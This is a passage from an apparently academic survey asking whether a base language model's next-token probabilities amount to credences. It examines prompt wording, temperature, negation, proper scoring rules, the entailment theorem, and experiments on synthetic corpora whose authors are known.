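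A defender could average over many wordings. Keeling and Street think this method would need its own argument for why the result reflects a credence. Somebody would also have to choose the wordings and their weights. The defender could also reply that people's answers depend on wording too, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. This is fair, but we can also judge people's beliefs by what they do, while a base model only continues text.

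### Asking about the opposite

We expect credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1. Within a single prompt, the shares of assent and dissent do, at 0.75 and 0.25. But the formula takes the credence in not-*p* from a different prompt, "Is it the case that Vikings did not reach North America before Columbus?" If 0.21 of the probability after this question goes to assent and 0.39 to dissent, the credence in not-*p* is 0.21 / 0.60, or 0.35, and the two credences add up to 1.10.

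*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) explains why a model's probabilities for a proposition and its negation may not add up to 1. Separate calls to the model create separate contexts, so the probability axioms alone don't force the results to agree. People who ask the negative question may more often be doubters writing for other doubters. If so, even a base model that predicts text perfectly should give probabilities that don't add up to 1.

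Hofweber and colleagues anticipate this. They regard adding up to 1 as a norm of rationality and deliberately leave it out of their definition of credence. A person with credences of 0.75 in *p* and 0.35 in not-*p* would be willing to pay 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if *p* is true and 35 cents for one worth a dollar if *p* is false. She would spend $1.10 and get back exactly a dollar either way. She would be irrational, but she would still have credences. They add that a base model isn't subject to the norm, because it learns from text that contradicts itself, and it could have a credence above 0.5 in both *p* and not-*p*.

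This reply works well for negation, since people often have inconsistent beliefs, but less well for rewording, where the rule yields two credences in the same proposition and doesn't determine which one the model has.

The probabilities a model gives to a proposition and its negation can add up to something far from 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B, a chat model, 160 items that each had exactly one correct label out of three. They asked whether it was true that the label was X and, separately, that it was not X, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The sum of the two "yes" probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model favoured "no" for both questions. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122, and the model leaned towards "yes"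 for both questions.

Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the measurement method, not only from the model's underlying judgement. They tested only one chat model this way, and they cite another comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

### Guesses and continuations

Wagner and Abend object to this whole approach, however carefully one counts the answers. They argue that how texts continue, what the best answer is, and how often events happen each have their own probability distribution. Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose that people who write about its tosses mention heads 70% of the time, perhaps because "heads" comes to mind more easily. Then "heads" has a probability of 0.7 in the distribution of text, 1 in the distribution of best answers, and 0.6 only in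 the distribution of events.

A base model learns the distribution of text, which can contain reports or guesses. Suppose everyone knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If a passage says that a witness saw the toss and always reports the result honestly, the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. If it says that somebody has to guess before the toss, the right prediction depends on how people guess. If half of them always pick the likelier side and the other half guess heads 60% of the time, the model should give "heads" 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8.

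A question prompts a guess because the text after it usually comes from somebody trying to answer correctly. Wagner and Abend's clearest example comes from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probabilities of "are" and "is" should match how often people write each word. But if the prompt quotes this fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next, a good answerer should always say "are" if it is the more common continuation, so its probability should be close to 1 even if people write "is" fairly often. Hu and Levy (2023) expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities after both prompts. Wagner and Abend think the difference Hu and Levy found is to be expected and doesn't reveal a defect in the models.

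This is a serious problem for the Minimal Assent Connection because its prompt is a question. If everyone who might answer the Viking question is 75% sure and, like the ten historians, writes the answer they think is more likely, the formula will give a probability of 1. Replacing the question with a plain sentence would avoid prompting people to guess but would bring back reporting bias.

### Asking for a number

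Wagner and Abend prefer to ask the model to state a probability, either as a number or in words such as "likely", which they call second-order prediction. If a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, the best answer to how likely heads is would be "60%", so an answerer who aims for accuracy no longer has a reason to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their actual probabilities. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better. If a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24, whereas a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.40.

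The May 2026 preprint allows training a separate probability estimator as the one alternative to stated probabilities. The ICML conference abstract, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, makes no such exception and calls stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method".

Soundness here means having the right target, and it doesn't guarantee good estimates. Wagner and Abend admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, although they cite evidence that token probabilities are worse. Other work has found further weaknesses:

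- The 960 probabilities that Li and colleagues' chat model wrote took only eight distinct values, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05.
- Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated how much someone could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this measure of incoherence tenfold.
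- The prompt can push the numbers in one direction. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) used one that invited models to "err on the side of caution" and give moderate probabilities when unsure.

After "How likely is it that Vikings reached North America before Columbus?", a base model gives some probability to "90%", some to "50%" and some to "Who cares?", because different authors would write each of these. As Keeling and Street observe, any number a model outputs is one of several it might have output, so we would need another rule to combine them into a single credence. Wagner and Abend don't expect pretraining to be enough for stated probabilities to work as credences, and say that in practice the method relies on extensive further training. Using stated probabilities is therefore an alternative to treating the averaged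 distribution as a credence, and can't be used to defend that claim.

### Which choices are arbitrary

To read a credence from a base model's output, you have to choose the prompt, which answers count, how to treat everything else, and the temperature setting. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* treats the prompt as a "design rule" and has the application define the categories of answers, so the person measuring chooses both.

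Temperature is the easiest of these to fix. A network first gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and then converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, where *T* is the temperature:

*P(k) = exp(x*ₖ*/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(x*ⱼ*/T)*

Users can set the temperature, *T*. At *T* = 1, "Yes" is four times as probable as "No" in the Viking example, so counting only these two answers gives a credence of 0.80. At *T* = 0.5 the ratio becomes 16 to 1 and the credence 0.94, and at *T* = 2 they become 2 to 1 and 0.67. Keeling and Street object that a credence should depend on the model and not on a user's settings. Sampling methods cause a similar problem for anyone who estimates a credence by asking the model repeatedly. Top-*p* sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, this model would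 always reply "Yes".

Keeling and Street accept that *T* = 1 is a plausible exception, because developers typically use it in training, and that sampling from the full distribution doesn't distort it. Pretraining penalises the network for the probabilities it gives at *T* = 1, so these are the ones that should match the text, and *T* = 1 is the right setting for predicting tokens. But if a model's answers were better calibrated at *T* = 2, we couldn't tell from its training on text which set of numbers expressed its beliefs. Keeling and Street also conclude that, even with the distortions removed, we have no positive reason to think that the distribution of answers reflects a credence.

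Normalisation is also defensible, because dividing the probability of assent by the total probability of assent and dissent gives the conditional probability of assent given that the reply takes a side. This probability becomes less informative as fewer replies take a side. In Li and colleagues' test, the "yes" and "no" tokens together usually had about 97% of the probability, but a base model may well continue with something else.

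The choice of prompt is the hardest to justify. The empty prompt is the only one that requires no wording decisions, and it also fits the idea of a prior predictive distribution. But it contains no question, so the probability it yields is a share of documents rather than of answers.

A defender could accept a range instead of an exact number, but this would work only if different prompts gave similar numbers. In the Viking example, the normalised rules gave between 0.74 and 0.83 at *T* = 1, and "about three quarters, maybe a bit more" is a good description of someone's confidence. In Li and colleagues' test, however, different prompts sometimes gave very different numbers. The chat model gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label was "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from another, and only 0.42 that it was not, which would imply 0.58 that it was. A range from 0.11 to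 0.58 is too wide to show whether the model's credence in the label is above or below one half.

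## Arguments over whether the distribution is about text or about the world

Suppose researchers agreed on one prompt, one way of counting answers and one temperature, so that a base model had exactly one text probability for each proposition. If the text probability that the Moon landings happened were 0.771, that number could still be either a degree of belief about what happened in 1969 or a degree of belief only about what people write.

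### The case for the view

The best case for the view starts from the fact that pretraining penalizes a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who faces it can't expect to lower it by exaggerating or understating her confidence. A chat model may score better by sounding sure of itself, if its raters like that. Pretraining gives a base model no such incentive, so a defender can argue that its probabilities are sincere.

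The averaged distribution also doesn't favour any single character. Someone defending it as the model's own credence can say that the model has this distribution before a context determines which character it plays.

An average can be a person's own credence. Suppose someone isn't sure which of three weather models to trust. She multiplies each model's probability of rain by her credence that the model is right, and adds up the results. The total is her credence in rain, even if none of the models gives that figure. The author mixture looks like the same kind of sum.

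Finally, the network's weights fix the distribution. With an empty prompt and a temperature of 1, nobody has to choose an expert for the model to imitate or decide how to phrase the question, so the average looks like a property of the model rather than of its user.

The comparison with the weather fails because the weather sum averages the probability of rain under each model, while the author mixture averages the probability that each kind of author will assert the landings. The Moon sum that corresponds to the weather sum would average the probability that the landings happened, given each kind of author. For a forecaster who is certain of the landings, that probability is 1 whoever is writing, so the sum is 0.70 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1. The author mixture has 0.98, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.50 in place of the ones.

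The point about the weights is also weaker than it looks, because the weights depend on which documents developers select for the corpus. Suppose a developer deletes a random half of the documents by mistaken authors. The text probability of the landings rises from 0.771 to 0.817, although the developer has learned nothing new about the Moon. A reader who knew about the deletion could allow for it in forming her own view, but a model that has to predict the remaining documents should give 0.817.

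### What the scoring rule rewards

A proper scoring rule draws out a forecaster's probability for whatever event settles the score. In pretraining, that event is which token comes next. Suppose again that 77.1% of documents assert the landings, and that the forecaster is certain they happened. With natural logarithms, which give a penalty in units called nats, her average penalty for a forecast of 0.771 is:

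0.771 × (−ln 0.771) + 0.229 × (−ln 0.229) = 0.54

If she gives 0.99 instead, which is closer to her world credence, it is:

0.771 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.229 × (−ln 0.01) = 1.06

Almost all of the second penalty comes from the 22.9% of documents that deny the landings. So training penalises a model for reporting its world credence whenever that differs from the frequency in the text. The same is true for a forecaster who isn't certain the landings happened. Suppose her world credence is 0.87 and she expects 70% of documents to assert the landings. Her expected loss is then 0.61 nats if she reports 0.70 and 0.71 nats if she reports 0.87.

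To elicit her credence about the world, we would have to score her on whether the landings happened, which requires someone who knows the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make this point about probes, small programs that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. Using a strictly proper scoring rule to train a probe to give credences requires statements labelled true or false. Pretraining has no such labels. Wagner and Abend note that one can learn about one distribution from samples of another if one knows how the two are related, but the training penalty does not supply that knowledge.

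Three claims about the next-token distribution are easy to confuse here:

- The text claim: it is a credence about what text comes next.
- The evidence claim: it carries evidence about the world, which somebody could extract.
- The world claim: it is a credence about the world.

The scoring argument supports the text claim but not the world claim. A scoring rule gives a person a reason to report an opinion she already has. In pretraining, though, the rule produces the numbers, so there may be no opinion behind them. Calling these numbers credences, even about text, therefore requires some further reason to think that a base model has credences at all.

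The evidence claim requires much less. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, even though the snow knows nothing about animals.

### Fiction, mistakes and truths that nobody writes

In the Moon example, the probability that a document denies the landings is 0.229. Mistaken authors account for 0.120 of this, novelists for 0.050, trolls for 0.045, and slips or sarcasm by informed authors for 0.014. Each source poses a different problem for the claim that the distribution is about the world, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

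Novelists and trolls who write that the Moon landings were faked aren't mistaken about what happened. If every mistaken author learned the truth tomorrow and started to write like an informed one, documents would still deny the landings with probability 0.112, mostly because of fiction and trolling. A credence can be badly wrong and still be a credence, but that point applies to a model that has picked up other people's mistakes, and fiction and trolling aren't mistakes. The novelists' 0.050 would be doubt about the landings only if the model had taken novels for history, and such a model would be bad at predicting how novels continue.

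If we remove fiction and trolling, the text probability of the Moon landings rises to 0.842, and most of the remaining 0.158 comes from people who sincerely believe that NASA faked them. Their mistake counts in proportion to how many documents they write, regardless of how good their reasons are. If a newspaper prints a false report that a thousand websites copy, and later prints one correction, the corpus has 1,001 documents containing the false report and one correcting it.

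Wagner and Abend's general argument uses two conditions. When someone has to say what happened without having seen it, the probability of each answer will match the probability of the event if the speaker's estimate is correct and the speaker gives each answer as often as that estimate implies. Misinformed writers violate the first condition, and writers who misreport their opinions violate the second. Wagner and Abend's flat-Earth example, in which one American in ten says that the Earth is flat, mainly involves misinformed belief. The share of people who say so measures how common the opinion is, not the probability that the Earth is flat.

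They add a complaint that would apply even if every opinion in the survey were reasonable. If a model reproduced the survey, about one user in ten would get a fully confident answer that the Earth is flat, possibly with no mention that anyone disagrees. They prefer a single answer saying that most people believe the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them, and that a minority believes otherwise. This complaint is about how a model should answer questions, so it doesn't show what a base model believes. But the preferred answer illustrates that one can know all about the minority without sharing any of its doubt that the Earth is round.

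Wagner and Abend assume that a model ought to estimate what is true. Anyone who makes only the text claim can reject that standard, since 10% may be an excellent prediction of what people say. But a defender of the world claim has to accept it, because a credence about the shape of the Earth ought to respond to evidence about that shape.

Finally, reporting bias would remain, because many truths are too obvious to write down. Almost everybody has two lungs, so people rarely mention it. When a writer mentions how many lungs someone has, it is usually because one is missing. A corpus of honest and well-informed articles could therefore make "one" a more probable continuation than "two" after "The number of lungs she has is". Wagner and Abend list obviousness as a source of bias alongside deception and inaccurate observation. The difficulty mostly affects claims about particular people. Textbooks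 state that humans have two lungs, and hardly anyone denies it, so the general proposition should have a high text probability.

All these arguments count against the world claim but not the text claim. They don't refute the evidence claim either, because a person who knows how novelists, trolls and medical writers behave can often infer what is true from what they write.

### What a base model's states are supposed to do

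Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that some of a base model's internal states represent the world, but they deny that these states are beliefs. Their objection doesn't depend on trolls or mistakes in the training text.

Their argument depends on what makes a state defective. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, my belief is defective even if it gives me more confidence in the kitchen, whereas merely imagining that I am the head chef isn't defective just because it is false. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and a state with a different standard isn't a belief. The job of a base model's states is to match the probabilities of tokens in the training data, so a state that helps with this does what it is supposed to do, whether or not it is true.

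They extend this to a network that builds a model of the world to predict text. That model might well be accurate, but if a simpler and less accurate one made better predictions, the less accurate one would meet the standard instead.

The two standards can also conflict over coherence. Suppose a base model's credences, by the formula based on assent and dissent, are 0.75 that Vikings reached North America before Columbus and 0.35 that they didn't. If they did, the sum of the squared errors is 0.0625 + 0.1225, or 0.185. If they didn't, it is 0.985. Credences of 0.70 and 0.30 would lower these sums to 0.18 and 0.98. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any credences that break the laws of probability can be improved in this way. So a person with these credences who wants to be right about the Vikings has a reason to change them. But if 0.75 and 0.35 match what people write after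 the two questions, a base model that moved to 0.70 and 0.30 would predict text less well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence is a norm for models that aim at truth, and that base models generally don't.

They allow several ways for a model to acquire that aim. Developers can train it further to be truthful, connect it to a camera, or choose its training text because the text is true. Training on text that merely happens to be true is not enough. Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. Oddly, only the first network could then have beliefs, even though no measurement would distinguish the two.

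Another objection is that the training objective alone may not set the standard for a model's states. Natural selection shaped human brains by their effect on reproduction, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the standard for our own mental states is reproduction, not truth. The natural reply is that truth became part of what our beliefs are for because it was useful. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the philosopher W. V. Quine's observation that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. But if usefulness can make truth the standard for human beliefs, it could do the same for a base model's states wherever accurate states improve its predictions. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled what makes truth the standard for a state.

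The argument is more convincing when we apply it to the output alone. In the Moon example, 0.771 is the correct next-token probability and 1 would be an error, even though the landings happened. But a credence of 1 in something true is perfectly accurate. So the standard for the output is the one we would expect for a credence about text rather than about the world.

### Whether the whole model has an opinion

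Andreas denies that a language model trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs has beliefs as a whole. He thinks beliefs exist only for the individual authors the model imitates in a particular context. He also denies that such a model is an agent with something to communicate, because the documents it generates contradict one another even if each is internally consistent.

A defender could answer that a credence of 0.771 would also produce contradictory documents if the model asserted the landings 77.1% of the time. But this doesn't explain how the probability changes within a document. Suppose each author decides independently, at every mention, whether to assert the landings, and the model's first sampled mention is a denial. The probability that the next mention in the same document asserts the landings drops from 0.771 to 0.29, because most authors who deny the landings once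 are mistaken or trolling. Someone who was 77.1% sure of the landings and let a random number decide what she wrote wouldn't become less sure because of that number. The drop makes sense as an update about who is writing, which we would expect if the text claim were true.

However, the network could still have an opinion despite contradictory documents, just as an actor can play a believer one night and a sceptic the next while being sure of the facts. Andreas's remark also doesn't apply to propositions on which all the authors agree.

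### Modelling the world in order to predict its authors

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable language model has to model much more than the people whose writing it predicts. What people write depends on their surroundings, as a match report depends on what happened in the match. They therefore find it implausible that a large model simulates only one author at a time. They expect it to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and the rest of the world more roughly, because additional detail improves predictions less and less.

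In one argument, pretraining is like learning to predict what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. Events influence what people put on the internet, and developers collect this text, filter it and split it into tokens. A good predictor needs hidden states that represent parts of the world and a model of how the camera turns those parts into text.

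If this is right, a base model might contain something like the forecaster's world credence *c*. But the comparison also shows why the model's output would be something other than *c*. Hubinger and colleagues use an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. A camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault, and a program predicts the camera's pictures. The program might predict that the diamond will stay where it is, or that a thief will take it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted picture shows a diamond in both cases, so you can't tell from the picture which of the two the program predicted.

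Careful prompting doesn't solve this problem. A user can give the model a text reporting that the diamond is safe, which amounts to telling it what the camera shows, but can't give it the fact itself. Putting a respected newspaper's web address at the top of the prompt makes reliable journalists more probable as authors, but the address is also text, and somebody could have faked it.

Hubinger and colleagues consider this a plausible description of large language models but don't claim to have shown that it's true. One alternative they list is that a model is a loose collection of heuristics.

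Levinstein and Herrmann defend a similar possibility against two sceptical arguments. Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots" that put words together without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argued that the mechanisms inside a bare language model can't be sensitive to truth, because it only models which words are likely to follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a system can track the truth as a means to some other end. An investor who cares only about her returns still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Likewise, distinguishing truth from falsehood might help a network predict text.

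They think it is largely up to experiments to show whether predicting text rewards accurate beliefs. They point to models of evolution and learning in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and to others in which it is better not to form beliefs at all.

Their investor example answers the sceptics well, but it doesn't support the claim that the distribution is about the world. Suppose she is 90% sure that regulators will approve a company's new drug. She sells her shares anyway, because the price implies a 95% chance of approval. An observer would be wrong to infer from the sale that she expected rejection. Her trades depend on her beliefs, but also on prices and on what other investors think. The next-token distribution corresponds to her trades. It may depend on an estimate of what is true, but it also depends on who is likely to be writing and what they would say.

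### Learning from what other people say

A defender of the view can point out that people also learn most of what they know from others. Hardly anyone who believes that the Earth is round has measured its shape. If learning from testimony ruled out beliefs about the world, people would have very few of them.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that training on text settles the matter. Hofweber and colleagues contrast base models, which learn from contradictory text, with people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But people's sources contradict each other too. How a person handles the contradictions matters more. She can assume that one set of facts lies behind all the reports, and give each report the weight its source deserves.

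Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the Moon landings happened and reads one document that asserts they did. How much she should change her credence depends on who wrote it. The chances below come from the earlier example, which assumes that authors' responses would be reversed if the landings were a hoax.

| Author of the assertion | Chance of asserting the landings if they happened | Chance of asserting them if they didn't | Her credence afterwards |
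|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Mistaken | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Troll | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Novelist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A novelist's assertion doesn't change her view of the landings, and a troll's makes her doubt them. Counting documents gives all four assertions the same weight.

Levinstein and Herrmann describe someone who predicts share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts use information from the uncle, but they aren't his opinions, since he acts on his own bad predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann use this example to warn that a probe could extract accurate probabilities that aren't the network's credences. The warning also applies to correcting a base model's text probabilities for trolls and mistaken authors. The corrected figure may be an excellent estimate, which supports the evidence claim, but we can't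 assume that it is the model's own credence.

The credence of a reader who weighs sources will also move further from the text probability as she reads more. Suppose she has read 20 documents by authors she can't identify, of which 15 assert the landings and 5 deny them. If the authors wrote independently, each assertion favours the landings by odds of 0.771 to 0.229, or about 3.4 to 1, and each denial counts against them by the same odds. The five denials cancel five assertions, and the remaining ten together favour the landings by about 187,000 to 1. So she should be almost certain of the landings, even though only 0.75 of the documents assert them. With a larger corpus, her credence would approach 1 and the share of documents asserting the landings would settle near 0.771.

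A base model also has to learn something about sources, because it can't predict what a troll will write without inferring that the writer is probably a troll. It might contain an estimate of the facts that gives very little weight to what trolls say. But its next-token distribution still has to include what trolls will write, so it can differ from that estimate.

### Recovering meaning from text probabilities

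The most rigorous support for anything like the evidence claim comes from the entailment theorem of Merrill and colleagues. Write *p(xy)* for the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. For speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe, *x* entails *y* exactly when:

*p(xy) = p(xx)*

Suppose every speaker believes exactly ten sentences. Forty per cent of speakers believe that John has three cats, 30% that he has two, and the rest that he has fewer. A text begins with "John has three cats" said twice with probability 0.40 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.004. It begins with "John has three cats. John has at least two cats" with the same probability, because everyone who believes the first sentence believes the second. A text begins with "John has at least two cats" said twice with probability 0.70 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.007, but it begins with "John has at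 least two cats. John has three cats" with probability 0.004. This difference shows that having at least two cats doesn't entail having three.

The "worlds" in the proof are speakers' states of belief, so John may have no cats. The theorem can show how the meanings of sentences relate to one another, but not which sentences are true.

Even so, the assumptions about speakers are strong. Each speaker's beliefs have to form one complete and consistent description, so no speaker can hold contradictory opinions or overlook what their beliefs imply. Trolls and novelists, who write things they don't believe, don't fit these assumptions unless we treat their pretended beliefs as real.

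A second version of the theorem assumes more lifelike speakers, whom Merrill and colleagues call Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice. They prefer sentences that give a listener a lot of new information for little effort. With $ for the end of a text, *x* entails *y* exactly when:

*p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)*

The idea is that a sentence adds nothing once the speaker has said something that entails it. "I have a cat" is as pointless after "I have two cats" as after "I have a cat". This assumes the listener takes in everything the first time. In a later correction, the researchers added that the equation can also hold for some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

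Merrill and colleagues doubted that the method would work on the language models of the time. They estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the equation depends on *p(yy)*, the probability of saying the same thing twice. Such texts are rare, so a model can get their probability badly wrong with almost no increase in its training loss.

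In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the test on real models, including GPT-2, OPT and the first two generations of Llama. They took the logarithm of each side of the equation and used the difference as a score. Pairs in which the first sentence entails the second should score about 0, and other pairs should score higher. On four general collections of sentence pairs labelled by people, the score distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance, but in the opposite direction, with entailment pairs tending to score higher. Models that were better at predicting text tended to distinguish them better. The original direction worked better on some narrower tests, such as sentences that differ in "and" and "or".

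The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, restaurant reviews and other text for sentences that the five sentences before them entailed. These made up 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source. The researchers estimated that speakers who always avoid redundancy would produce at most a few per 100,000. Some writers repeated a point for emphasis. For example, one reviewer complained about a lemon in his beer, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Other writers ended with a summary or a conclusion.

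The researchers found that speakers who repeat things in case the listener missed them probably couldn't produce the reversal. Speakers who give reasons before stating a conclusion might produce it, but the researchers' account is preliminary. They also couldn't rule out systematic errors in the models' probabilities.

Anyone relying on the theorem's assumptions about speakers would have read these probabilities backwards on all four general collections. The probabilities did contain evidence about entailment, but extracting it required the right account of how people write. Recovering the forecaster's credence in the Moon landings from her text probability requires the same kind of knowledge.

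## Experiments on corpora whose authors are known

Nobody can check a web-trained model's text probability for the Moon landings against the share of documents that assert them, because nobody knows that share or who wrote the documents. An experimenter who writes the corpus herself knows both. She can decide what each simulated author believes, how much each one writes and which statements are true, then train a small network on the result. Suppose 30% of the documents that discuss a true statement assert it. If the network gives the statement a probability of 0.30, it has copied the frequency, but if it gives 0.60, something else has affected the output. She can then change the corpus to find out whether the cause was the statement's truth or a feature that happened to go with it, such as a formal style or a simple rule.

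### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas ran a very simple experiment of this kind in 2022. He generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, with equal numbers written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. With no labels to show who wrote each article, Andreas used them to train an LSTM, a kind of network that was common before transformers.

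He then had the network generate new articles. Type A authors could have written 31% of these and type B authors 33%, while only type O authors could have written the other 36%. These shares are close to the true ones of one third each. The slight excess of type O may include articles in which the network failed to keep to one type of author, since an article that switches from A's statements to B's looks like type O's work.

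Andreas also trained a linear classifier to read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, and it was right for 98% of new articles. This may be about as good as possible. Suppose each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. Then one in 16 type O articles begins with five statements from the same set, and nobody could tell these from articles by type A or B authors. Since a third of the articles are type O, the best possible accuracy is about 98%.

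In a final test, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from type A articles. The network then generated type A text 89% of the time and type O text otherwise, so the information about the author affected what it wrote. These results fit the author mixture well. But Andreas never specified which statements were true, so his experiment couldn't have revealed a preference for truth.

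### Counting the authors' votes

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) compared a network's probability for each statement with the share of authors who believe it. Their artificial language has 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". Each simulated author ranks some of the 200 people by height and writes only statements that agree with this ranking. Betz and Richardson created 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, had each group write about 100,000 texts, and trained a separate network on each group's output. The networks can fill in blanks as well as continue text, so to find the probability that one person is taller than another, they blanked out the relation between the two names and recorded the probability of "taller".

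They compared the network's output with a vote in which each author counts as 1 for asserting the statement, 0 for denying it and 0.5 for staying silent. When more than two thirds of the authors took a position, the root-mean-square difference between the output and the vote was about 0.10 to 0.15, so the output followed the vote fairly closely.

When no author took a position, the vote was 0.5 by definition and the typical gap was 0.34 to 0.44. Since the gap can't exceed 0.5, the networks' probabilities were quite extreme for statements that nobody had made or denied. There may be some basis for this, because if one author ranks Ann near the top and another ranks Bob near the bottom, it is reasonable to guess that Ann is taller, even if no author has ranked both. But overall, the networks' probabilities were also mostly more extreme than the votes, except where many authors strongly disagreed.

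Betz and Richardson were mainly interested in consistency. Suppose one author ranks three people from tallest to shortest as Ann, Bob, Cal, a second ranks them Bob, Cal, Ann, and a third ranks them Cal, Ann, Bob. Two of the three authors think Ann is taller than Bob, two think Bob is taller than Cal, and two think Cal is taller than Ann. Each author is consistent, but the three majority opinions can't all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Some networks violated as many as one in five of the consistency constraints checked. Networks tended to violate more constraints when their authors' votes did (the correlation was 0.54).

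However, this test is stricter than the laws of probability. It requires the two lowest of three such probabilities to add up to no more than 1, and 2/3 + 2/3 is more than 1. But someone can coherently give each of the three rankings a credence of 1/3, which gives her a credence of 2/3 in each of the three comparisons. In general, a weighted average of coherent credences is also coherent. The contradiction appears only if we turn each 2/3 into a "yes". So the discursive dilemma doesn't rule out that an average over authors is a credence.

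In later experiments with 60 corpora by 15 authors each, Betz and Richardson tested directly whether the networks' probabilities obeyed the laws of probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to about 1, but the method nearly guaranteed this, because "taller" and "shorter" were alternatives for the same blank. The networks did worse on other laws, and their probabilities after reading several statements depended on the order of the statements. This would be a fault in a set of credences, but it may help in predicting text. The simulated authors put conclusions after premises, so the order of their statements is a clue to what they will write next.

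In both sets of experiments, the networks became more consistent after training on texts they had generated from the statements they gave high probabilities. In one set of groups in the 2022 study, this reduced violations from roughly 15% of the constraints to less than 4%. More training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement. Training on the generated texts moved the networks' output away from the authors' votes and towards internal consistency. But there was no fact about who was really taller, so we can't say whether the output also moved towards the truth. A network trained on its own output is also no longer a base model in the ordinary sense.

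### Facts in a noisy corpus

For *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated over a million short documents that mixed these facts with wrong answers to the same questions. The answer they treated as true was always the most frequent. A transformer with 83 million parameters learned to give that answer more than 90% of the time.

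The network usually identified the most common answer, but its probabilities were much less accurate. They differed by 0.23 to 0.24 on average from those of a Bayesian model that counted how often each answer appeared. Some of this gap may come from the Bayesian model's prior. That model starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer, so its probabilities also differ from the authors' frequencies. If the corpus gives one answer seven times and another three times, the Bayesian probability of the first is 8/12, or 0.67, when only two answers are possible, but 8/30, or 0.27, when twenty are.

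The researchers then adjusted the network's weights to change individual facts, such as where somebody had studied. In their corpus, a person's education affects her likely occupation. The network learned the new place of study, but when this should have changed the most likely occupation, it gave the correct new one only 1% of the time. It also broke basic rules of logic both before and after the change. Someone who thought a man was an architect, then learned that he had studied medicine, would probably reconsider that belief. This network's probabilities seem more like separate records for separate sentences. But the network was small, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

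### Truth or predictability

In that corpus the true answer was also the majority answer, so a network that copied the majority would have looked truthful. Krestnikov (2026) removed this confound in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by generating 5,000 mathematics problems and including each one twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a corrupted one. In some corpora the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced all the errors in a given type of problem. In both cases, a network that copied frequencies would favor neither the correct nor the corrupted solutions.

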